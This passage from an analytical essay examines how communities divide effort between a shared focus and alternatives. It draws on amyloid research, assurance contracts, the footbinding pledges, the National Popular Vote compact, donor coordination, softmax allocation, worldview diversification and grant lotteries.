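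The results strengthen the case that amyloid contributes to the disease. They also suggest that some persistence was worthwhile, since several earlier antibodies had failed and a field that gave up then might never have developed the later ones. But they do not show that the field divided its effort well. An approach can be worth pursuing and still have too many people working on it, as method A did in Kitcher's model when all six researchers used it. Whether amyloid had too many depends on whether the last researchers to join would have achieved more elsewhere, and a successful amyloid drug is little evidence either way.

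Some alternatives to amyloid drugs have also failed. In November 2025 the drug company Novo Nordisk announced that semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug, had not slowed Alzheimer's in two trials with about 3,800 participants. One negative result is weak evidence about the many other approaches. In a review of drug development, Cummings and colleagues counted 138 drugs in trials in 2025, aimed at 15 disease processes. So amyloid does not monopolise current trials, whatever its influence in earlier decades.

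### Covid-19 vaccines and the Human Genome Project

Concentration can also succeed, as it did with Covid-19 vaccines. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccine that December. Watson and colleagues (2022) estimate that vaccines prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year of use. The effort concentrated on one goal, but the American government's programme, Operation Warp Speed, supported several types of vaccine because nobody knew which would work.

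Riccaboni and Verginer (2022), in *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research in the life sciences*, compared topics related to Covid-19 with unrelated ones in 3.6 million papers. Papers on related topics increased more than sixfold, while those on unrelated topics fell by 10–12% and publications from clinical trials fell by 24%. Grants also moved towards Covid-19.

This is closer to direct evidence of crowding out than anything in the amyloid case, because the number of papers on unrelated topics fell, not just their share. But the pandemic also closed laboratories and kept patients out of hospitals, which would have reduced other research even if nobody had switched to Covid-19. Journals may also have published Covid-19 papers faster and delayed others. These figures cover all research on Covid-19, so vaccine research accounts for only some of the loss. Even if it accounted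 for all of it, the vaccines would probably have been worth a temporary fall of this size.

The Human Genome Project's effect on other research is harder to judge. Between 1990 and 2003, it spent about $2.7 billion, in 1991 dollars, on sequencing human DNA. Some biologists had opposed it because they feared it would take money from smaller grants. NIH's budget roughly doubled between 1998 and 2003, so many other projects grew too, though they might have grown more without the genome project.

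Unlike a bet on one theory of disease, the project also produced results that were useful to researchers with many different theories. Yet having a list of all the genes did not lead researchers to study them evenly. Gates and colleagues (2021) found that 22% of gene-related papers published in 2017 referred to 1% of genes.

### Which effects are causal

The deaths of leading scientists provide the best evidence of cause and effect. Outsiders moved into subfields that had lost a star, and these subfields had not been diverging from the others beforehand. Outsiders also moved in after sudden deaths, which nobody could have prepared for. It is less clear why they had stayed away until then. Azoulay and colleagues found less entry where the star's collaborators had more control over grants, but they describe this as a correlation because such subfields may differ in other ways.

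Myers's comparison of equally good applicants is also fairly strong evidence that targeted grants change what scientists study for a few years. His $4 million estimate is less certain, because it depends on a model of how scientists weigh money against the trouble of changing direction. The retractions that Hill and colleagues studied make it likely that moving to a new topic itself reduces the impact of scientists' work. The size of the drop in impact among scientists who chose to move is harder to interpret, because they may differ from those who stayed.

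The findings about field size, AI tools and physicists' collaborators are correlations. The studies of molecules and yeast genes establish that researchers prefer familiar subjects, but the claim that this slows discovery depends on a model. During the pandemic, Covid-19 research and laboratory closures both reduced other work, and the figures do not separate the two effects. For amyloid, there is credible testimony that the dominant view made other work harder, but no estimate of how much research it prevented or what that research would have found.

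The evidence that people struggle to leave a topic, or to enter one that somebody else dominates, is therefore stronger than the evidence that popular topics leave science as a whole with too little variety. Several of the studies also measure success by citations, which are a poor guide here because a paper on a neglected topic has few potential readers to cite it, however valuable it is.

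## Getting enough people to commit to a joint strategy

The ten researchers could stop working alone if each signed a promise to join the project if at least five others also signed. Nobody would then risk being the only one to join. Economists call this an assurance contract, meaning that the pledges bind only if they reach a stated target. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter use the same rule, charging backers only if a project reaches its funding goal.

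A plain assurance contract removes the risk of acting alone, but it gives nobody much reason to sign first. If everyone expects the campaign to miss its target, signing takes some trouble and achieves nothing, so nobody signing can still be an equilibrium. In *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998), the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed that, if the campaign fails, everyone who signed should receive a bonus.

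Freiman suggests that effective altruists could fund political reform this way. In his example, each donor pledges $5,000 to a campaign for freer immigration, which needs $10 million to succeed. If the pledges fall short, donors get their money back with an extra $200. The target requires 2,000 pledges, so a donor's choice has these results:

| Pledges from other donors | If you pledge | If you don't pledge |
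|---|---|---|
| 1,998 or fewer | The campaign fails and you have $5,200 | The campaign fails and you have $5,000 |
| Exactly 1,999 | The campaign succeeds | The campaign fails and you have $5,000 |
| 2,000 or more | The campaign succeeds | The campaign succeeds and you have $5,000 |

In the first row, a donor who is sure the campaign will fail should pledge anyway and give the $5,200 to another charity. If everyone expected failure, everyone would pledge and the campaign would succeed, so universal pessimism is no longer an equilibrium. Pledging is worse only in the third row, where the campaign doesn't need the money. The simplest version of Tabarrok's contract removes that row by requiring everyone to sign. Signing is then the best choice whatever others do, which is why he called the contract "dominant". A campaign with thousands of potential donors can't require them all to sign, but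 it could stop accepting pledges at 2,000.

In the second row, the deciding donor's choice affects all 2,000 donors' money. If the campaign fails, they all get their money back, and together they could save about 2,000 lives. The deciding donor should therefore complete the contract only if the reform would do more good than that. Freiman instead compares the thousands of lives that the reform might save with the one life that a donor could save with $5,000. That would be the right comparison if the others had already given their money irrevocably.

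### Who pays the bonus, and how to set the target

Freiman doesn't say who would pay the $200. In Tabarrok's proposal, an entrepreneur pays it if the campaign fails and profits if it succeeds. The worst case for the organiser is a campaign that falls one pledge short, which would cost 1,999 × $200, or $399,800. An organiser who kept $100,000 from each success could cover such failures by succeeding four times in five. A wealthy supporter could instead guarantee the bonuses, and would pay nothing if the campaign succeeded.

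The bonus doesn't benefit a donor who cares about the total good done if the supporter would otherwise have given the $200 to an equally good charity, because it only moves money from one altruist to another. It works better if the money would otherwise have done less good. The bonus can also attract people who don't care about the reform and hope to earn 4% on their money when the campaign fails. If enough of them sign up, the campaign will succeed and they will have to pay for it.

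Laboratory experiments suggest that refund bonuses help. Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas found in *Enhancing Fundraising with Refund Bonuses* (2017) that groups funded shared projects more often when contributors would receive a bonus if the campaign failed. With Tabarrok, they reported in *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding* (2021) that bonuses could raise the success rate by half or more. Offering them only to early contributors worked about as well as offering them to everyone, and cost less. But participants in these experiments knew what each project was worth to them and how much money it needed, which donors to a political campaign don't know.

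Setting the target too low can be worse than having no contract. Suppose the ten researchers think the project needs five people when it needs six. Their contract takes effect with five signatures, the project fails, and the group produces 5 units instead of the 10 it would have produced without a contract. If they think the project needs seven people, they produce 33 units, only 1 less than the best total. So an organiser who is unsure should choose the higher target, provided enough people are willing to sign. If only six of the ten are willing, a target of seven prevents a project that could have succeeded.

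### The pledge against footbinding

In China, parents used pledges to escape a much more harmful equilibrium. For centuries most Chinese families bound their daughters' feet, starting at about age six to eight. They bent the four smaller toes under the foot and forced the sole towards the heel, which caused years of extreme pain and may have killed one girl in ten. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie, 1996) argues that the custom survived for the same reason as female genital cutting, which is that a family that stops alone spoils its daughters' chances of marriage. Even some people who thought footbinding useless continued it for this reason.

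China's Manchu rulers tried to abolish footbinding in 1665, with severe penalties, and again by edict in 1847, but had little effect. In 1874 missionaries founded a society for Chinese converts, whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The missionaries borrowed the idea of a pledge from American campaigners against alcohol. Western women started a national society for the non-Christian elite in 1895, and a Chinese society founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. The societies also argued against footbinding in terms that fitted Chinese culture, and told people that it was disapproved of abroad.

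The promise about sons makes the promise about daughters much safer to keep. If only one family in 200 would accept a bride with natural feet, parents who leave their daughter's feet unbound take a serious risk with her future. But if 100 families whose children might marry take the pledge, their daughters can marry one another's sons whatever the rest of the country does. The threshold is therefore the number of families needed for a workable marriage market, which may be a tiny share of the population. Each family that joins also makes it safer for others to join.

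Unlike an assurance contract, the pledge took effect before a set number of people had joined, so the first members needed some other reason for confidence. The converts may have had such a reason if they expected their children to marry within the church.

Mackie cites figures from Tinghsien, a conservative rural area 125 miles south of Beijing, where the rate of footbinding fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. These figures presumably describe girls of the age for binding, since older women's feet remained deformed. If footbinding was a convention that tipped, one would expect a rapid collapse like this after centuries of stability.

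Economic change could also explain the decline of footbinding, especially in villages. In *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), the anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates argue that footbinding kept girls seated at handwork such as spinning, and that families abandoned it when factory goods made this work less valuable. In their survey data, girls who earned money from handwork had about twice the odds of having bound feet. A second analysis of mostly the same data found them only 1.24 times as likely to have bound feet. It also found that women who knew about the government's ban as girls were just as likely to have had their feet bound as those who didn't. The pledge societies probably hastened the change in cities, where they were most active, but their role in rural areas like Tinghsien is much less certain.

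Mackie proposed using the same kind of pledge against female genital cutting in Africa. In 1998 he learned that villagers in Senegal who had never heard of his article had already invented one. He reports that it succeeded in the village of Malicounda and that neighbouring villages then made similar pledges. Reviews of campaigns against cutting have nevertheless described overall progress as slow.

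### The National Popular Vote compact

Some American states are using an assurance contract to try to change how the country elects its president. Each state has a number of votes in the Electoral College, which chooses the president, and nearly every state gives all its votes to the candidate who wins there. A candidate can therefore become president with fewer votes nationally than an opponent, as happened in 2000 and 2016. Members of the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact promise to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national vote instead. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *An Act Relative to the Agreement Among the States*, the promise takes effect only when the member states together hold a majority of electoral votes (270 of 538).

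In early December 2026 the compact was 48 votes short. Kaback (2026), in *Is this the end of the Electoral College?*, counts 18 states and the District of Columbia as members, with 222 votes between them. In that November's elections, Democrats won full control of five more states that could join: Pennsylvania (19 votes), Michigan (15), Arizona (11), Wisconsin (10) and Nevada (6). If no other state joins, the compact needs Pennsylvania, Michigan and any two of the other three, because the five states have only 42 votes without Pennsylvania and 46 without Michigan. Votebeat's *Democrats are within reach of neutering the Electoral College* (2026) gives 20 July 2028 as the deadline for that year's election.

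The condition helps explain how the compact could gather members for 20 years without taking effect, since states that joined early gave up nothing while they waited. But it doesn't protect states from what they would lose if the compact succeeded. The five states whose votes the compact now needs are battlegrounds, where presidential candidates concentrate their campaigns, and they would lose this advantage. According to The New Republic's *Democrats Win Enough Seats Nationwide to End Electoral College*, Nevada's Democratic governor vetoed the compact in 2019 for this reason, and Democrats in Michigan failed to pass it when they controlled the state in 2023 and 2024.

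NPR's *An effort to circumvent the Electoral College may be within reach* (2026) adds that leaders may hesitate to have their state be the one that brings the compact into force. Arizona's governor, who used to support the compact, has not said recently whether her state should join. A state that prefers the present system has most reason to refuse when its signature would be decisive. More assurance about what other states will do can't solve this problem, but compensation might.

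The compact also limits when members can leave. If a state withdraws in the last six months of a president's term, its withdrawal doesn't take effect until the next president or vice president has qualified for office. Terms end on 20 January, so a state that withdraws from 20 July onwards because it dislikes the polls or the result is still bound for that election. At other times it can leave freely. If all five states joined, the compact would have 283 votes, and Michigan's departure alone would reduce it to 268 and suspend it. The compact would probably also face lawsuits, since the Constitution requires Congress to consent to agreements between states.

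### The giver's dilemma

A group can have enough willing contributors and still disagree about who should pay. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* (2014) describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who would each pay to fill the same charity's funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob plans to fill it, she can give her money to something else, and Bob can do the same if he learns of her plans. Each therefore has a reason to hide their plans and wait. As Effective Altruism Concepts points out, they may leave the charity with nothing, even though they agree it is the best, because each funds a different second choice.

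GiveWell's solution is for Alice and Bob to be honest and pay half each. In the earlier example of two such donors, the one who paid for the whole agreed project counted 12 units of good, while the other counted 16. If they split the cost and spend the rest on their own second choices, each counts 14 units: 10 for the agreed project, 3 for their own second choice and 1 for the other's. This assumes that half the money does half the good. Neither donor then gains by waiting for the other to pay.

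In 2014, GiveWell thought that the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections, should receive at most $6.3 million. A donor who planned to give it $1 million thought the limit should be $8.3 million. If GiveWell had counted this gift towards its own target, the charity would have ended up with $6.3 million, as if the donor had given nothing. If the donor had kept the plan secret until GiveWell's other donors had met the target, the charity would have received $7.3 million. They agreed on the midpoint of these two totals, $6.8 million, so that the donor would not regret having been honest.

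The same problem arises between one very large donor and many small ones. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, expected to give GiveWell's recommended charities more than all individual donors combined. It could have waited until the end of the year and brought each charity to the total it wanted that charity to receive, but then individuals' choices between those charities would have made no difference. Instead, it announced its grants in advance.

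Good Ventures also left part of the charities' funding needs for others to meet. *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* objects that this treats small donors as opponents before they have done anything uncooperative. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, defends the policy in *How should large donors coordinate with small donors*. He says Good Ventures paid in full for opportunities it thought much better than its other options. For those only slightly better, he expected that paying in full would push other donors towards less effective giving.

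The disagreement depends largely on where the small donors' money would otherwise go. Suppose a charity does 1.1 units of good per dollar, the large funder's next best option does 1, and the small donors' next best does 0.5. The small donors should then fund the charity, because a dollar from each side does 2.1 units of good in total, compared with 1.6 if the large funder pays. But if the small donors' next best option does 1.2 units, the large funder should pay, for a total of 2.3.

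### Free riding among funders

Funders with different favourite causes can make a similar mistake about a cause they all value. Suppose a utilitarian and an environmentalist have $1,000 each, and both count a dollar spent on climate change as 1 unit of good. The utilitarian counts a dollar spent on AI safety as 1.5 units, and the environmentalist counts a dollar spent on conservation as 1.5. Neither sees any value in the other's favourite cause. The first number in each entry below is the total good by the utilitarian's standards, and the second is the total by the environmentalist's.

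| | Environmentalist funds climate work | Environmentalist funds conservation |
|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian funds climate work** | 2,000, 2,000 | 1,000, 2,500 |
| **Utilitarian funds AI safety** | 2,500, 1,000 | 1,500, 1,500 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each funder does better by funding their own favourite, whatever the other does, so climate work gets nothing. Yet if both funded climate work, they would do a third more good by each funder's own values. If a third funder had yet another favourite and also valued climate work at 1, cooperation would double the good done by each funder's values, from 1,500 to 3,000.

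Some effective altruists worry that their movement's usual method of choosing causes can lead to what economists call free riding. A donor who doesn't fund climate work because many others already do is relying on them to pay for something the donor also wants. If the others reasoned the same way, they might stop paying too. But these effective altruists don't conclude that free riding is always wrong, since cooperating with people who will never cooperate in return wastes money.

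One reply is that the example depends on the favourites being only slightly better than climate work. If each funder thought their favourite ten times better, two funders would do much better by their own standards if each funded their own favourite. With constant returns, more than ten funders would have to cooperate for all of them to gain. Effective altruists often believe that causes differ by at least this much.

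With diminishing returns, two funders can gain by cooperating even when the difference is this large, but the gain is small. Suppose the good each cause does grows with the logarithm of its funding, and each funder gives their favourite cause ten times the weight of climate work. Acting separately, they would spend about 4.8% of their money on climate. The best agreement would raise this to 9.1%, and each funder would gain as much as if both budgets had grown by 1.7%. If they gave their favourites only 1.5 times the weight, the gain would match a 5.6% increase in both budgets.

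Another reply is that cooperation needs a partner who notices and responds, and the many people who fund climate work can't decide together to support AI safety in return. This is a good objection to giving in the hope that a whole movement will reciprocate, but it is weaker when two large foundations can negotiate.

Funders with almost nothing in common may also gain more from not working against each other than from joint projects. If each spends money persuading the other's supporters to change causes, much of their effort cancels out, so both could do better by agreeing to stop.

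### Moral trade

An agreement between the utilitarian and the environmentalist to fund climate work is what the philosopher Toby Ord calls moral trade. In *Moral Trade* (2015), he describes exchanges between people with different moral views in which each side thinks the result is better. For instance, someone who cares about animals but feels no duty to help the poor could give 1% of her income to fight poverty if someone with the opposite priorities promises to stop eating meat. Donors to opposing political campaigns could similarly agree to give their money to a charity they both like instead.

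In such trades, each side has to trust the other to keep the bargain, which is hard to check when the promise concerns what someone eats at home. Each also has to believe that the other would not have done the same thing anyway. Suppose the animal advocate values a year of the other person's vegetarianism at 10 units and loses 4 by making her gift. The trade is worthwhile for her only if she thinks there is less than a 60% chance that the other person would have given up meat without it.

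People can also exploit the second kind of trust by exaggerating how badly they would otherwise behave, or by starting to do something harmful so that others will compensate them for stopping. Some moral views forbid certain trades. Someone who thinks that eating meat is simply wrong may refuse to eat it even if eating it would persuade two other people to stop. Willing traders also have to find each other and agree on terms.

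An organisation can make some of these trades easier. If two donors to opposing political campaigns pay into an account that it controls, it can send equal amounts from both sides to charity, and neither donor has to trust the other to pay. But it can't easily tell whether a donor intended to support the campaign. Someone who wanted the charity to have the money all along could pose as a supporter of either side and divert a matching sum from the other.

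## Dividing effort between a shared focus and alternatives

A community that has gathered enough people for one joint project still has to decide what everyone else should do. 80,000 Hours recommends a "portfolio approach" to this decision. Members list the opportunities that are good enough for someone in the community to take, then work out the best way to divide people among them. Each member then makes the choice that moves the community closer to that division.

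That choice depends on comparative advantage, meaning what a person does well relative to the other people available. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gives an example in his 2017 talk *How Can We Best Work Together As a Community?* Charlie and Dora have to fill a research job and an outreach job. Charlie would do 2 units of good in research and 1 in outreach, while Dora would do 10 in research and 2 in outreach. Charlie should take the outreach job, although he is better at research and Dora is better than he is at both. Together they would then do 11 units of good, but only 4 if they swapped jobs. Greg Lewis, a doctor, reasoned like this when he chose to work on preventing pandemics. He thought that AI might be the more important problem, but the community had few people with medical training.

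The portfolio approach doesn't need central management, but members need to know a good deal about one another. 80,000 Hours suggests that they use surveys of the community's skills and ask employers how they compare with other applicants. Even then, they can only guess the mix of skills the community will have in future, which is the mix that matters. Donors can use a simpler rule that needs less information. Each gives to any opportunity that meets an agreed standard, until it has enough money or the donor has covered half its funding gap.

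80,000 Hours has also estimated what the best division might look like if everyone agreed on which problems matter most:

- 40% of effort on the most effective area;
- 23% on the next one or two;
- 15% spread over neglected areas that might later prove to be the best;
- 12% on research into priorities;
- 10% on areas with a high probability of success.

It warns that any of these figures could easily be wrong by ten percentage points or more.

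### The case against putting everything into the top option

Kulveit and Leech (2022) criticise a simpler method they call "argmax", in which a community estimates the value of each option and puts everything into the one it rates highest. The name comes from the mathematical function that picks the input with the largest output. But they think the method works fairly well for a donor adding a little money to global health, where people know the main options and estimates change slowly.

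Choosing the top-ranked option works less well for a whole community. Later recruits add less than earlier ones, partly because mentors and support staff are scarce, and many people are badly suited to any one cause. If everyone chooses from the same list, nobody looks for options missing from it. When two options have similar estimates, a little new evidence can send people back and forth between them, and Kulveit and Leech say some people have lost years this way.

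The highest estimate is also likely to be too high. Suppose ten options are equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error. On average, the highest estimate will exceed the true value by about one and a half standard deviations. An option may rank first partly through luck, and the one ranked second or third may be better.

Kulveit and Leech propose dividing effort by a rule called softmax. If uᵢ is the estimated value of option i, its share of the effort is

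exp(uᵢ/T) ÷ [exp(u₁/T) + exp(u₂/T) + … + exp(uₙ/T)].

T is called the temperature. When it is close to zero, nearly everyone works on the top option, and when it is very high, people divide almost evenly among the options. The community should start with a high temperature, while it knows little, and lower it as it learns.

Suppose ten people have three options with values of 3, 2 and 1. At T = 1, the three exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, so the top option gets 67% of the effort, the second 24% and the third 9%. That puts about seven people on the top option, two on the second and one on the third. At T = 2, the split is about five, three and two.

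### Thresholds come first

To compare these divisions, suppose that an option's output is its value times the square root of the number of people working on it, so each additional person adds less than the one before. In the last column, the top option also needs at least six people to produce anything, like the ten researchers' joint project.

| People on each option | How the community might arrive at this | Total output | Total if the top option needs six people |
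|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | Everything on the top option | 9.49 | 9.49 |
| 7, 2, 1 | Softmax, T = 1 | 11.77 | 11.77 |
| 6, 3, 1 | Highest possible total | 11.81 | 11.81 |
| 5, 3, 2 | Softmax, T = 2 | 11.59 | 4.88 |
| 0, 8, 2 | Giving up the top option | 7.07 | 7.07 |

Without the threshold, both softmax divisions produce over 20% more than putting everyone on the top option, and both come close to the best total, so the exact temperature hardly matters. With the threshold, it matters a great deal. At T = 2, the five people working on the top option are too few to meet the threshold and produce nothing, so the community would do better to move them to other options. 80,000 Hours' suggested 40% would fail in the same way here, since it would put only four of the ten people on the top option.

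The community should therefore first decide whether to meet the threshold, by comparing the best division that gives the top option at least six people with the best one that gives it none. Once six people have committed to the top option, perhaps through a pledge, the other four can each go where they add most. The first adds 2 units on the second option, the next adds 1 on the third, and the last two add 0.83 and 0.64 on the second. A seventh person on the top option would have added only 0.59. The total is 11.81 units, compared with 7.07 if nobody works on the top option.

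If the community isn't sure that six people will be enough, it can still estimate whether trying is worthwhile. The four people working elsewhere produce 4.46 units even if the top option fails. Committing six people is therefore better than giving up the top option if its chance of success is above about 35%. A community with two such projects and ten people has to choose one, because putting five on each would produce nothing.

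Softmax also doesn't determine who should work on which option. Kulveit and Leech intend the community as a whole to follow it, but a community without a central authority has nobody to set the temperature or assign people to options. If each of the ten people chose at random, using the T = 1 shares as probabilities, fewer than six would choose the top option about 22% of the time.

### Whether softmax is the right rule

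Critics of the proposal pointed out that it included no proof that softmax gives the best division of effort, or even a nearly best one. Softmax maximises the average value of the options people work on plus T times the entropy of the division, which measures how evenly people are spread. But this justifies the rule only if evenness is worth that much, and the formula has no term for diminishing returns, the main reason for spreading out.

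The formula's result also depends on the units. If the community wrote the same three values as 6, 4 and 2 and kept T at 1, softmax would put nine people on the top option and one on the second. Adding 100 to every value would not change the division, even though the options would then be almost equally good.

A well-informed maximiser would diversify without softmax, as the table shows. Kulveit and Leech call this "enlightened argmax" and agree that people who knew enough about every cause, and coordinated perfectly, could use it to get all the benefits of spreading out. They still defend softmax, arguing that people can't do this calculation well and instead take a ranking from one of a few organisations and adjust it slightly for their own skills. With softmax, they can at least see that the second and third options need people too, so someone working on one of these doesn't need to convince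 themselves that it is the best.

Commenters on the post also disagreed about whether too many effective altruists work on AI. One feared that readers would conclude that fewer should work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. This commenter thought too few did, because many underestimated the danger or found the work intimidating. Another thought too few people in the world worked on it but too large a share of effective altruists did. A third said other areas were making little progress because the best people kept leaving them for AI, but wasn't sure the division of effort was wrong.

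Softmax can't settle this dispute, because the commenters disagree about its inputs. To settle it, they would need evidence of what the next capable person would achieve in AI and in the area that person would otherwise choose. Leech said that he and Kulveit both spent most of their time on AI, so they were arguing for spreading out, not for leaving AI.

### Funding several worldviews

A large funder can divide its own money without waiting for others to agree. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) explains why the organisation now called Coefficient Giving does this. It defines a "worldview" as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. For instance, GiveWell estimated that giving $100 to the Against Malaria Foundation prevented the loss of about one year of human life, while figures from Karnofsky's organisation suggested that campaigns against cages gave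 hens the equivalent of a year of life for each cent. If a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a person's, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If it matters 1% as much, they do 100 times as much, and if hens don't matter at all, they do no good.

Karnofsky's first argument for diversifying uses expected value. He guessed that in many causes, giving ten times as much would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a funder is choosing among ten worldviews, and one is five times as good as each of the others. If a tenth of the budget produces 1 unit of good under an ordinary worldview, it produces 5 under the best one, and the whole budget produces 10. Dividing the money equally produces 5 + 9 = 14 units. On these assumptions, equal division is better as long as the best worldview is less than nine times as good as each of the others. Karnofsky accepted that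 differences of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns.

His second argument doesn't require a common scale. People with different values who didn't yet know which of them would be rich might agree that whoever became rich should give something to each person's favourite cause. By the same guess about returns, the rich person would give up at most about half of what they could have achieved by their own standards, and the others would gain far more. Karnofsky did not think an individual giving even $100,000 a year should diversify like this, since one person's gifts seldom exhaust the best opportunities in a cause.

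*Worldview Diversification*, Coefficient Giving's current explanation of the policy, lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. The main argument for the policy is now that these worldviews can't be compared on a single scale. Coefficient Giving therefore divides money largely by how credible each worldview seems, without a precise formula, and accepts that the result won't be the best by any one standard.

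Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a different test, whether an extra dollar would do about as much good in one fund as in another. This test makes sense within a worldview, but not between worldviews that have no common scale for measuring good. The letter says that Coefficient applies it only "sometimes" across causes, and that some budget decisions still move money from one worldview to another. Those decisions depend on its leaders' judgement, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a particular division follows from the policy. On the EA Forum, for instance, Dalva objects to the extra money for GiveWell, arguing that AI, biosecurity and several other areas offer much higher returns over ten years.

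Growth has made some of these choices easier. According to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient was on track to give $2 billion in 2026, and nearly every fund had a larger budget than before. Its spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Coefficient also wants to think less about the marginal dollar, according to the letter, because many of its best grants went to organisations that did not exist until its staff found a founder or helped to set them up. These organisations had their own threshold, and a funder that only compared existing applicants would have missed them.

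A donor who puts everything into one badly neglected cause may still be making society's portfolio more balanced, according to a comment on *The train to crazy town*. Someone replied by asking whether this applies even to Coefficient, whose giving in 2025 was about 0.001% of the world's annual output. Despite this small share, Coefficient is a very large funder within several small causes, so its returns there can diminish quickly.

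### Reserving effort for exploration

Trying an unfamiliar option is more useful in a community than for one person alone, because everyone can act on the result. Suppose 100 people will spend ten years on work that produces 1 unit per person per year. If five of them spent the first year testing an alternative, they would give up 5 units of output. If there is a 5% chance that the alternative is 20% better, and everyone would then switch to it for the remaining nine years, the expected gain from the test is 9 units. One person working alone would need five of their ten years to do the same test and could expect to gain only 0.05 units from it.

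80,000 Hours suggests, as a very rough guide, that a community should spend 5–30% of its resources on gaining information, through research or by trying new approaches. In a community of 3,000 dedicated people, that would be 150 to 900 people, and 80,000 Hours guessed that effective altruism had fewer people doing this. Individuals can explore too, but only a funder or a large employer can set aside part of a budget for it.

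One early bet that worked is MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. When Coefficient Giving first funded it in 2019, with $250,000, it was a side project run by students, and its first group had five fellows. It now takes several groups a year, each of around 100 people. But this example was chosen because it succeeded, so it doesn't show what such grants achieve on average.

Exploration is wasted if nobody acts on the findings. In the example, if only half the community were willing to switch, the test would be worth 4.5 units, which is less than it takes to run. 80,000 Hours adds that few people may be good at this kind of work. A small trial can also make a threshold strategy look worthless, because one person working on it alone produces nothing.

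### Choosing grants by lottery

Funders whose reviewers have the same tastes may keep choosing the same kind of work. A partial lottery limits the reviewers' influence. Usually, they reject applications below a quality threshold, and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest. According to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), funders that have done this include the European Research Council, the Volkswagen Foundation and New Zealand's Health Research Council. Supporters hope that lotteries will save reviewers' time, reduce bias and help risky ideas.

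The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, began using a lottery for its small grants in 2022. About 60% of applications pass its quality threshold. The Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that the number of applicants rose by about 70%. The share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%, but their share of applications also rose, from 13% to 19%. Much of the increase in their share of awards therefore seems to come from a change in who applied, and other things may have changed over the same years. The Academy extended the trial to 2028, partly because it did not yet know what research the grants had produced.

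A German funding programme held a lottery before peer review. Applicants sent an outline of up to 1,500 characters, and a draw selected 500 applicants to write full proposals for reviewers to judge. Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* reports that women's chance of success rose by almost a quarter. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (2025) estimates that the process cost 68% less than ordinary review, and about half of the applicants preferred it. But reviewers still make the final choice, so this version does less to protect ideas they dislike.

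New Zealand's lottery made a randomised trial possible, because chance alone decided which shortlisted researchers received money. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) followed 88 of them for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers, but the plausible range ran from 0.67 to 1.39, so winning could have substantially reduced or increased output. The trial compared winners with losers, so it doesn't show whether a lottery chooses better research than reviewers do. None of these results measures whether lotteries lead funders to support a wider range of topics.

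A lottery that treats every application above the threshold equally may also fund a weak proposal and reject a clearly stronger one. Many funders therefore accept the best applications outright and draw lots only among the middle group, but this makes small differences in score matter again. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, give an example with eight proposals and two awards. One proposal wins outright and two others have an even chance of the second award. If a reviewer gives a fourth proposal one more point, it joins the draw, and its chance rises from zero to one in three. In real review data, they found that a one-point change in a single review could alter a proposal's chance of funding by more than 30 percentage points.

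They solve this by making each proposal's chance of an award rise steadily with its score. They multiply each score by a fixed number, shift every result by the same amount, and treat anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. They choose the shift so that the final chances sum to the number of awards. In an example with four proposals and two awards, the chances are 0%, 20%, 80% and 100%. This rule balanced stability and quality better than a version of softmax did, both in their proofs and in data from real reviews.

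Only a funder can run a lottery, and it has to decide what counts as one entry. If the six people needed for a joint project each enter separately with a 50% chance of winning, all six will win less than 2% of the time. A funder that wants to give such projects a fair chance should let the team enter together.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

A community can also focus on one option for a limited time and then reconsider. 80,000 Hours partly did this in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. 80,000 Hours planned to identify signs that its new focus was a mistake and to revisit its goals after 2025, but it set a "reasonably high threshold" for changing course and gave no fixed conditions for doing so.

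A reader, untanglerfish, asked 80,000 Hours to publish the conditions under which it would reconsider its strategy. For example, it could promise to return to a broader focus if AI investment fell below a stated sum or if models failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. Such a promise would make it harder to reinterpret disappointing evidence. 80,000 Hours referred to "AGI by 2030" in 2025, but changed this to "within the next decade" in early 2026 because it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. Without a stated condition, outsiders cannot judge how much further its forecast would have to move before it reconsidered the strategy.

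The proposed conditions would still miss an important reason to leave. Even if AI keeps advancing, so many people could come to work on its risks that another recruit would do more good elsewhere. Reviewers should therefore also check how much the latest recruits have added. For a threshold strategy, it is better to set a date by which enough people must have joined, because the first recruits add nothing and this check would end the work too early.

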